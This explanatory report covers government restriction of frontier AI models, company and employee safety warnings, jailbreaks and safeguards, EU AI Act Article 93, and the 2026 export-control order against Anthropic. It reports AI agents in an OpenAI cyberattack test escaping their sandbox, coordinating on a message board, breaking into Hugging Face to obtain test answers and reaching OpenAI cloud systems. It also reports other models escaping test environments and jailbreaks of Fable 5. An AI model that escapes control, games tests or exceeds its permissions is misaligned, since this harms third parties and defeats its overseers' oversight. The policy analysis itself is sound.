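# Government restriction of frontier AI models and protection of developers who raise safety concerns

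## What governments know about frontier models and what they can do

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. The best known come from OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google. For several years governments mostly let these companies decide when a model was fit for release. That began to change in 2026, most visibly in the United States, where the Commerce Department used its export-control powers in June to make Anthropic suspend foreign access to two of its models. But officials who want to restrict a model depend heavily on the company that built it, and on the people who work there, to learn that it is dangerous, so the rules on restricting models and the rules protecting people who give warnings affect each other.

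### Weights and hosted access

A company trains a model by running a vast quantity of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers and repeatedly correcting those numbers until the network predicts well. Further training rewards useful answers and completed tasks. California, New York and Illinois define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computational operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

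Training a frontier model produces a very large file of numbers, called the weights. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model.

Many companies keep a model's weights on machines they control and sell access over the internet, an arrangement called hosted access. The model runs on those machines, and the customer receives only its answers. The company can therefore log requests, filter answers, cut off a customer or withdraw the model from everyone. A government that wants a hosted model switched off has to reach only one company.

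Other companies publish the weights for anyone to download. After that, nobody can contain the model, as the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* points out, and other people can retrain it to get around its built-in protections. An order to the original publisher may stop new downloads from its own site, but it doesn't affect copies people already have. Theft of a hosted model's weights would create much the same problem. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If that gap holds, a government that shuts down a hosted model gains some months before an open-weight model has comparable abilities.

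### Safeguards and jailbreaks

A safeguard is a measure meant to keep a model from doing harm or helping someone else do it. Companies train the model to refuse certain requests, run separate programs called classifiers that scan for dangerous material and block it, and monitor how customers use the model after release. They use several safeguards so that if one fails, the others can still prevent harm.

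A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works across many kinds of request, while a narrow one works only in particular cases. No company has found a way to rule out jailbreaks. The *International AI Safety Report* describes tests in which sophisticated attackers, given ten attempts, got past safeguards about half the time. An official therefore learns rather little from the news that someone has jailbroken a model. It matters more how broad the jailbreak is and what the model can do without its safeguards.

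Deciding what a safeguard should block is also hard. Scale AI, working with a US government testing centre, wrote 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, and tested roughly 30 frontier models on them. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question had possible harmful uses, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The researchers expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but did not find this pattern.

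### The route a warning takes

Employees of the company that trained a model are usually the first to see a dangerous ability in it. They work with the model before anyone else does, and often with fewer safeguards, because testing the worst it can do requires turning some of them off. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, expect the gap between what companies know and what governments know to grow as companies use unreleased models more.

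Outsiders mostly see what AI companies show them. The US and British governments test models too, but the American tests depend on the companies' consent. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) therefore slightly overstates the problem when it says that safety claims rest entirely on the companies' own tests or on assessors the companies pick.

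In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested how well two of its models, one of them unreleased, could carry out cyberattacks. It switched off the classifiers that normally block such work. It ran the models as agents, programs that pursue a task through many steps without supervision, inside a sandbox, a computing environment with no internet connection. The agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents found a message board that some of them had improvised, and that 700 took part in the attack.

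Inside a company, the finding has to reach someone who can stop the work. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an OpenAI team had already noticed in late May that an agent was using the message board and that agents were going online without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. The on-call staff traced it to agents using the message board to move through the network, but decided that the test could go on. A warning can therefore fail to stop the work even if nobody hides it. OpenAI later wrote that, with hindsight, some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

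Management then has to decide whether to tell anyone outside the company. In this case the victim, Hugging Face, disclosed the break-in first, on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its own models were responsible. We can't know whether OpenAI would have published as quickly if Hugging Face had not. Reuters has since linked OpenAI to a May incident in which agents hijacked a German website, which nobody disclosed at the time.

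Outside evaluators are organisations that test a company's models or review its safety claims. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company uses them because it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Instead, it shows the material to evaluators and lets them publish reasoned conclusions. But the company sets the terms. OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, study the Hugging Face incident. At OpenAI's request, they agreed not to examine how effective its safeguards had been, or how well it had investigated and repaired the failure. According to Mission Local, OpenAI also limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. That period excludes both the signs in May and 19 July, when, according to Axios, the agents began a break-in that gave them administrator-level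 access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems.

A company may still control what an evaluator publishes, even after giving it wide access. In November METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR could freely state its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions had taken place, so its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports them, and readers know roughly where evidence is missing.

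A government body may never receive the finding. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires companies to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. An official of that office told a hearing in August that the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold". Three of the law's four categories of incident require actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer to escape control, but only outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and only if the episode shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena had anticipated the problem in July, arguing that nobody can establish these things without the information that a report is supposed to supply. The office says the legislature never meant every cybersecurity incident at an AI company to be reportable. That is a fair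 reading of the statute, but it leaves the state without official notice of a case like this one. A draft bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would drop the requirement of actual harm and send reports to a federal centre, but the United States still has no comprehensive federal AI law.

A report that reaches a government may go no further. California's statute, as reproduced by CounselStack, exempts these reports from the state's public records law. Officials may pass them to the governor, the legislature or the federal government after weighing trade secrets and security. There are good reasons for this confidentiality, since a description of a dangerous flaw can help someone exploit it. But the public learned of the Hugging Face incident from the victim, the company and the evaluators whom the company admitted, not through the reporting law.

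### Company warnings and employee warnings

AI companies are one source of warnings to governments about frontier models. A company gives a warning as an organisation, after its managers and lawyers have agreed on it. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold and might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and it paused some internal work on the model (Fortune, 2026). A company that warns about its own model risks a delayed product, an investigation or an order to shut the model down. Companies can also warn about a competitor's model.

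An employee who warns about safety acts as an individual, sometimes against the employer's wishes and often with the employer's information, and risks their job and career. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in October. OpenAI said that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with the evaluator METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Neither account is detailed enough for an outsider to choose between them. OpenAI itself had brought METR in, and METR was receiving information from both the company and its staff. But the company's decision to cooperate did not settle what an individual researcher was free to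 share.

Legislators already treat reports from companies and reports from employees separately. California covers company incident reports in its business code and employee reports in its labour code, and the draft federal bill covers retaliation against employees in a separate section.

Public debate is less careful, largely because "developer" means a person who writes code in the software trade but the company that trains the model in frontier AI laws. A call to "protect developers who raise safety concerns" could mean shielding Anthropic from the Commerce Department or shielding a researcher from Anthropic. These aims can conflict, since an employee who speaks up may break the same confidentiality rule that reassures a company about sharing its secrets. The statutory sense, in which the developer is the company and the people who work there are employees, is clearer.

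### The public bodies

Six bodies matter most, four American and two European.

- The US Commerce Department runs export controls through its Bureau of Industry and Security, which issued the June directive to Anthropic.
- The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models. It began as the AI Safety Institute and in autumn 2026 became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, so one office appears under three names.
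- The Department of Homeland Security contains the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which shares the job of setting up classified model tests with the Treasury and the National Security Agency.
- Congress alone can create and fund an independent authority to test or license models, as the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes.
- The EU AI Office receives information from companies under the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission has had the power to enforce since 2 August 2026.
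- The UK AI Security Institute researches what frontier models can do and advises on the risks.

The American testing centre is the closest the federal government comes to examining these models for itself. By May 2026 it had completed over 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and companies often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic all have agreements with it, but these are voluntary. The centre is small, with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and has no permanent head, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It has stopped publishing its findings on how safely particular models perform, but it still publishes on method.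 In November it asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft about measuring how much a model helps its user ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI).

### Acting on a warning without losing the next one

The Brennan Center reports that the Commerce Department's move against Anthropic apparently began with a tip from another company. The department had the power to act but needed someone to tell it there was something to act on. Most governments depend on such warnings most of the time, but anyone deciding whether to give one can look at what happened after the previous one. Arnold and Llerena observe that while reporting stays voluntary, companies that offer information draw more scrutiny than those that cooperate less.

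The aftermath of the Hugging Face incident only partly fits this pattern. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, other states told it to preserve documents, and California's attorney general announced an investigation. But Hugging Face had already made the break-in public, and prosecutors could hardly ignore an attack on another company's servers. The attention also didn't silence everyone, since Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents of their own in the following weeks. The problem is harder when nobody outside the company has noticed a danger, because the company and its employees can then stay silent. A government that responds to a warning with a shutdown, or fails to protect an employee from being fired for giving one, may not receive another.

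## Restricting a model compared with requiring safeguards

A government that receives a warning about a frontier model can respond with measures that range from mild, such as making the developer publish what it knows, to severe, such as forbidding anyone to train such a model. Of the seven measures below, disclosure and required safeguards leave the model available to everyone. The other five are restrictions because they limit who may use, release or develop it.

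| Measure | What it stops | Who bears the burden | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure: the developer must report or publish what it knows | No use of the model, but outsiders can protect themselves | The developer | The duty is, but publication isn't |
| Required safeguards: the model stays available if it has stated protections | Misuse that the safeguards catch | The developer, and users whose harmless requests the filters block | Yes |
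| Vetted access: only approved people may use the model | Misuse by anyone outside the approved group | Everyone without approval, honest or not | Yes |
| Disabling one capability | Misuse that needs that capability | Users with a legitimate need for it | Yes, if a filter does the blocking |
| Suspension: customers lose the model for a time | All outside use of a hosted model | Every customer, and the developer | Yes, though customers don't get the lost time back |
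| Recall: the developer withdraws a model already in use, with no date for its return | All outside use of a hosted model, but not copies of published weights | Customers, and anyone who built a product on the model | Partly, since customers may have moved elsewhere |
| Ban on development | Training of new models, and internal use if the ban covers it | Developers and future users | In law yes, but a lost lead over rivals may not come back |

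This ranking is approximate. Removing a model's ability to write code, for example, might hurt its users more than suspending it for a week. Safeguards also have drawbacks for users. Many complained that the filters on Anthropic's Fable 5 model were too broad, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company also began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, and it acknowledges that this has hurt it somewhat with customers.

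A narrow restriction can turn into a broad one. The June order against Anthropic covered only foreign nationals, but the company switched off both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Disabling a single capability is also difficult. For example, a model has to find a software flaw before it can fix it, so attackers and defenders use the same skill. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued during the June dispute that a developer could stop people getting round Fable's filters only by letting similar requests through or by removing most of the model's ability to code (Mowshowitz, in *AI #173*). His argument is weaker for abilities that few people need for honest work, such as designing a nerve agent.

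People who take the dangers seriously disagree most about a ban on development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that AI research and development should pause as soon as possible, to buy time for a deal with China. But if talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as he could without losing.

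### A test for suspension

A simple test can show when suspending a model is better than leaving it available with its safeguards. Suspend if

m × p × H > b

Here p is the chance, in any one week, that someone seriously misuses the model despite its safeguards, and H is the harm that would follow, so pH is the average weekly harm. The benefit of a week's access is b. An attacker who loses access to one model may turn to another, so m is the share of the harm that other available models would not enable.

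Suppose, with invented figures, that a week's access is worth $50 million and that a serious attack would do $10 billion of damage. If p is 0.001 and m is 0.2, suspension prevents an average of $2 million of harm a week, which is less than the access is worth, so the model should stay available. If p is 0.02 and m is 1, suspension prevents an average of $200 million a week, and the model should be suspended. The model's raw ability to do damage, H, is the same in both cases. The difference comes from weaker safeguards, which raise p by a factor of 20, and the lack of alternatives, which raises m by a factor of five.

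Officials can estimate m fairly quickly by giving the same task to other models. Anthropic did this in June and said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, among others, could match what the jailbreak had produced. That would put m close to zero for the flaws shown in the demonstration. But officials need to know m for everything else the jailbreak might unlock, which this test doesn't settle.

Nobody can measure p with much confidence, because serious attacks are rare and the developer holds most of the evidence. This makes the test nearly useless for very large harms. If H were $10 trillion and m were 1, a weekly chance of five in a million would be enough to justify suspension, but nobody can distinguish that from one in a million by testing safeguards. The decision then depends on whether the official has to prove that the model should be suspended or the developer has to prove that it should stay available.

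### What a short pause can buy

Officials are unsure of p and m, so a short pause may be worthwhile for what they learn during it. Suppose an official thinks the bad case above ($200 million a week) has a one in five chance and the mild one ($2 million) has a four in five chance. The average is $41.6 million, which is less than the $50 million benefit, so by the simple test the model should stay on.

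Suppose that a one-week pause would reveal which case is real, and that the danger would otherwise last another ten weeks. The pause costs $8.4 million on average, the difference between $50 million and $41.6 million. There is a one-in-five chance that it reveals the bad case, and keeping the model off then saves $150 million a week for ten weeks. Averaged over both cases, that saving is worth $300 million, more than 35 times the cost of the pause.

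However, the $300 million comes from the investigation, and investigators can often study a jailbreak while customers keep using the model. The official then learns the same thing without losing the $8.4 million. The chance to learn something therefore justifies a pause only if the investigation requires one. The clearest example is the release of open weights, because anything officials learn after the weights are published comes too late.

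The sums above also leave out the cost of discouraging the developer's next warning.

### The case for restriction

Supporters of restriction argue that a developer can switch a suspended model back on, but nobody can reverse the deaths from an engineered pandemic. This is a good reason to lean towards suspension when the two sides of the test are close. But suspension can also do permanent damage. Patients may die if a hospital's engineers lose their best tool for finding software flaws and ransomware gets in that week. Almost any capable model also carries some chance of irreversible harm, so if that chance alone justified suspension, officials would have to suspend almost all of them.

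Safeguards also fail, and Anthropic thinks it likely that people will eventually find universal jailbreaks. Under an approach it calls defence in depth, it tries to make universal jailbreaks very hard to find, keep the ones that are easier to find narrow, and monitor use closely enough to shut down an attack that gets through. Monitoring works only if the developer notices the attack and acts on it. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue after an alert.

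Some of the danger comes from models inside the company, and neither filtering nor suspending the public product addresses it. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and others escaped internal test environments over the summer, and that some hacked into real systems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, discusses Model 2, an unreleased Anthropic model that scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could stand in for the company's researchers. Mythos 5, one of the two models covered by the June order, scored 50.3%. An order against releasing Model 2 would have changed nothing, because Anthropic was using it only internally.

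The danger a model poses inside the company is therefore a reason to give government power over training and internal use. In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei writes that governments should be able to block internal training and deployment as well as commercial releases, through a well-defined administrative process. Lifland agrees, although he doubts that any process can avoid contested judgment calls while the science of risk assessment is so weak. He still thinks government review is better than trusting companies to weigh risks to the public against their own activities.

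Requiring safeguards is milder than restricting a model and has broad support. In September, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and 19 other organisations wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding government safety standards and more examination of models before companies deploy them, even internally (ARI, 2026). Several signatories regard advanced AI as a possible threat to human existence, but the letter contains no request for a ban on development.

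### The case for safeguards

Restricting a model takes it away from people who use it to defend computer systems. Anthropic said in June that defenders made daily use of the level of ability shown in the jailbreak to keep systems safe. A government can reduce this loss by letting vetted users keep the model, which works for banks and established security firms. It works less well for a volunteer who maintains widely used free software or a contractor who looks after a small clinic's computers, because neither is likely to be on an approved list.

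Suspending one model also achieves little if attackers can use another. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage of the November essay in which Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, m starts high for a model with an ability no other model has and falls within months, so a suspension helps most early in the model's life.

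But m also depends on how many models the rule covers. If a government suspends one company's model and leaves its rivals alone, attackers switch to a rival's model. If it sets the same condition for every developer it can regulate, attackers have to use older, open or foreign models, and m rises. The existence of rivals is therefore a strong argument against singling out one company but a weaker one against a general rule.

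Proportionality, the principle that an authority should use the mildest measure that will work, favours safeguards in most cases. But officials may not know in the first days which measure will work, and a mild one that fails allows the harm to happen. Still, a proportionate response makes it safer for a developer to be candid. A company that expects a deadline for fixing a narrow jailbreak has less reason to hide it than one that expects to lose the product.

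For ordinary narrow jailbreaks, the case for requiring safeguards is stronger than the case for restricting the model. The case for safeguards is weakest when someone finds a universal jailbreak in a model that can do serious damage and no comparable model is on the market, because p and m are then both high and a filter that has already failed can't lower them.

### Whether a standard can demand perfect jailbreak resistance

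If a legislature required models that nobody can jailbreak, no developer could show that it had complied. Anthropic suspects that no company can currently achieve perfect resistance to jailbreaks. It has an obvious interest in saying so, since it made this claim on the day it lost two models over a jailbreak, but the tests in the *International AI Safety Report* also suggest this.

Even if a model were perfectly safe, its developer would struggle to prove it. Before Fable's launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards, and none of them found a universal jailbreak. That is decent evidence that one is hard to find, but it can't establish that none exists. Some requests, such as asking a model to check a program for flaws, also look exactly alike whether the person asking is honest or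 not, so a filter that blocked every dangerous one would have to block the honest ones too.

A demand for perfection would therefore amount to a ban on release. Anthropic warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied the same standard to everyone. The warning is probably right, given how common narrow jailbreaks are, but a government can still set a demanding standard. It could require that a model withstand a stated number of hours of independent testing without a universal jailbreak being found, and that the developer detect and cut off a successful attack within a stated time. It could also set deadlines for fixing reported jailbreaks, and make these requirements stricter for models that could do more harm without their safeguards. Officials could check each requirement, but they would have to revise the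 figures often because attackers' tools improve along with the models.

### Article 93 of the EU AI Act

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act puts required safeguards and withdrawal in a single power. Under the text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, the European Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate", request a provider (the Act's term for a developer) to:

- comply with the duties in Articles 53 and 54, which apply to general-purpose models;
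- reduce a risk, if an official evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level", meaning roughly a danger of large-scale harm across the EU;
- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before the Commission requests any measures. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. A company that admits to a problem may therefore be able to keep its model on the market, but the Commission does not have to accept its offer.

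Under the EU AI Act, the Commission needs worrying results from an evaluation before it can ask a developer to reduce risks, but the clause on withdrawal has no such condition. Read literally, the harsher measure requires less evidence. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats withdrawal and recall as the most extreme option, for breaches of the Act or serious systemic risk. That fits the Act's preamble, reproduced by Springlex (2024), which presents all these requests as ways of enforcing developers' obligations and gives developers procedural rights. Lawfare also describes the "request" as a power to require action. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that fines under the Act run up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

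The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after the enforcement powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as Cornelißen reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

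In October the Commission confirmed that it had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents broke into outside organisations. The AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing their replies, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). Faisal's *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reported that formal cases could open that month or slip into January. The Commission had not announced any measure under Article 93.

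A small staff and doubts about the Act's scope may hold enforcement back. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, as Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026), although the office can appoint outside experts. Lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing, a doubt that Euronews raised in its original report, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The wording of Article 93 gives the doubters some support, at least on withdrawal, because a company can't withdraw a model that was never on the market.

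### Anthropic's pause on general release

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Johnson quotes the company as finding the classifiers "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Customers keep the models they already have. The pause is a restriction that depends on a safeguard, since Anthropic plans to resume general release when the classifiers are good enough.

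Amodei would like legislation to work similarly. Johnson reports that Amodei is open to limits on the computing power companies use for AI research, but prefers to block the training and deployment of models whose safeguards have not kept up. A new law could let the federal testing centre, CAISSI, decide when to do so. Lifland favours the limits on computing power.

The same essay describes several other steps that are easy to confuse with the release pause. Johnson connects a six-week delay to the release of Anthropic's latest model, but the passage StanislavKrym reproduces is about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. It also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring, and it will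 try waiting 14 days before using new frontier models to develop their successors.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Lifland's group estimates that the pretraining delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research would continue. Both could be right, since a company can lose much of its lead over rivals without greatly changing when someone builds a dangerous model. Lifland expects a larger effect from the 14-day wait, which he estimates would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid AI progress.

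Outsiders can't easily check how much Anthropic gave up. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished pretraining one set of models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. The announcement doesn't seem to have hurt the company financially. Nolan reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) that its shares jumped on the news.

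Anthropic has restricted itself before, pausing some training after its Claude models took unauthorised actions, as Mills and Sabin reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). But earlier in 2026 it had rewritten its main safety policy and dropped a promise to pause development if it thought its models were unsafe, according to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*. The release pause is no more binding than that promise was, because Anthropic decides when its classifiers are good enough and can resume releases without anyone else's agreement.

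## The June 2026 export-control order against Anthropic's models

Five months before Anthropic's voluntary pause, the US government forced a similar one on the company. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep two new models from foreigners, and the public could not use Fable 5 again until 1 July. Nolan (2026) reports in *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model* that the government had never before used export controls, which normally govern what companies send abroad, to halt a commercial AI model already in wide use.

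### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever applied. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme, could use it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) rates Mythos 5 above every other model, and above all but the most skilled human experts, at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anyone who fully bypassed Fable 5's safeguards would have had much the same capabilities.

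Amazon researchers got past some of Fable's safeguards. Fable then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials about this on Thursday 11 June, according to the media reports that Nolan collects. Amazon builds its own AI models, but it is also a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it also stood to lose from a shutdown. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, so Amazon may not have volunteered the warning.

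Accounts of the next day differ. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote that the administration asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that he refused. Senior officials said they had spent hours asking the company to work with them. But a source familiar with Anthropic said the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing before then about a national security threat. Both accounts may be true. Amodei argued in several calls with officials that the jailbreak was narrow, so he knew about the complaint, but he may not have known how seriously the government took it.

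The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 that Friday afternoon. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company needed a licence to give either model to any "foreign person", wherever located, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. The export regulations define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, and also include companies incorporated abroad. The order therefore covered some of Anthropic's researchers in the United States.

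The order still allowed Americans to use both models, but Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for all its customers. Lutnick seems to have expected this. When Amodei told him "This means we can't have the model out", he replied "That's the point", according to the reporter Amrith Ramkumar, whose post appears in Backlist's *New nugget in our latest story on the Anthropic Fable saga*.

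### How dangerous the jailbreak was

The government's case starts with Mythos's capabilities. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" (quoted in Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). An administration official said other models on the market fell short of Mythos and did not pose the same risk. An official also said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks (Transformer, *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*). If that was the real concern, better safeguards on Fable might not have prevented the order.

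Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, which gives an export attorney's view, defends the speed of the order. It argues that if officials thought a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous abilities, the cautious course was to stop the export first and settle the technical merits later. This argument is stronger for model weights, which nobody can recall once they are exported, than for a hosted model, which Anthropic could have switched off just as easily a week later. However, a serious cyberattack could take place within that week.

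Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026). When a member asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's testing centre. He would not confirm or deny that Jassy had contacted the White House.

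Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and the flaws minor. By 30 June it had tested several models besides GPT-5.5, and Claude Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 had found the same flaws too. All eight models that Anthropic tried on the single exploit reproduced it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. The government had justified the order as a way to keep the models from foreign military intelligence services such as China's. The Kimi result is especially awkward for the government because it shows that a Chinese hacker could have obtained those particular results without Fable.

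Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a lot of money at stake, but the government had Amazon's findings and could test the same models, so a false claim would have been easy to expose. More than 80 outside cybersecurity executives and experts supported Anthropic in an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the order, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models* reported that many signatories used other models for security audits every day.

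Anthropic also says that CAISI researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is hard to reconcile with Kessler's testimony that the same centre assessed the risk. The centre may have tested the original safeguards only after the order, or officials may have thought that even very strong safeguards were too weak for this model.

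### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, and daily talks followed. Sources told Bloomberg, in a report carried by Fortune (2026), that co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick while Amodei stayed in the background to reduce friction.

On 26 June Lutnick sent another letter, saying he had determined that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The exemption covered organisations on a list attached to the letter, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable 5 remained unavailable, so the version with fewer safeguards returned first. That sequence makes sense if officials worried mainly about who was using the model. They had in effect moved from suspension to vetted access. OpenAI adopted vetted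 access for its new GPT-5.6 the same day, at the government's request.

Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Mythos remained limited to approved American organisations while Anthropic and the government discussed wider access.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, a column for lawyers, found Fable "even touchier than before". Anthropic sets its classifiers to refuse some requests that are probably safe, which creates a margin that a jailbreak must get through before it reaches anything dangerous. The company says Amazon's jailbreak got only as far as this margin. If so, programmers now face more refusals because of a gap that had exposed nothing dangerous.

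*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce may reimpose the controls if Anthropic doesn't keep these commitments or if circumstances change. Anthropic has therefore agreed to give the government the kind of information that could lead Commerce to reimpose them. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reasonably calls the result a fragile truce.

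Anthropic's own list of commitments is more detailed. The company will give government testers early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It will also notify officials of significant jailbreaks, share its fixes for testing, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this continues work Anthropic was already doing with the government.

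It is also drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. A jailbreak scores higher if it:

- takes an attacker further beyond what existing tools can do;
- works for many different attacks;
- needs little skill or effort to turn into a real attack;
- is easy for other people to find.

If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would score very low on the first of these. When Lutnick sent his letter, neither the industry nor the government had an agreed scale of this kind.

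### What an "is-informed" letter does

Most export controls work from a public list, which the Bureau of Industry and Security divides into numbered categories. Exporters use the list to look up whether they need a licence to send an item to a given country. The bureau can bypass the list by sending an "is-informed" letter, which informs one company of a new requirement.

1. The bureau decides that some of a company's exports carry an unacceptable risk of a kind named in the regulations, such as helping a foreign military intelligence service.
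2. It writes to the company privately, without public notice or comment, and names the items and recipients it is worried about.
3. The company must immediately stop those exports unless it obtains a licence.
4. The company can apply for a licence through the bureau's website. The State, Defense and Energy departments review such applications.
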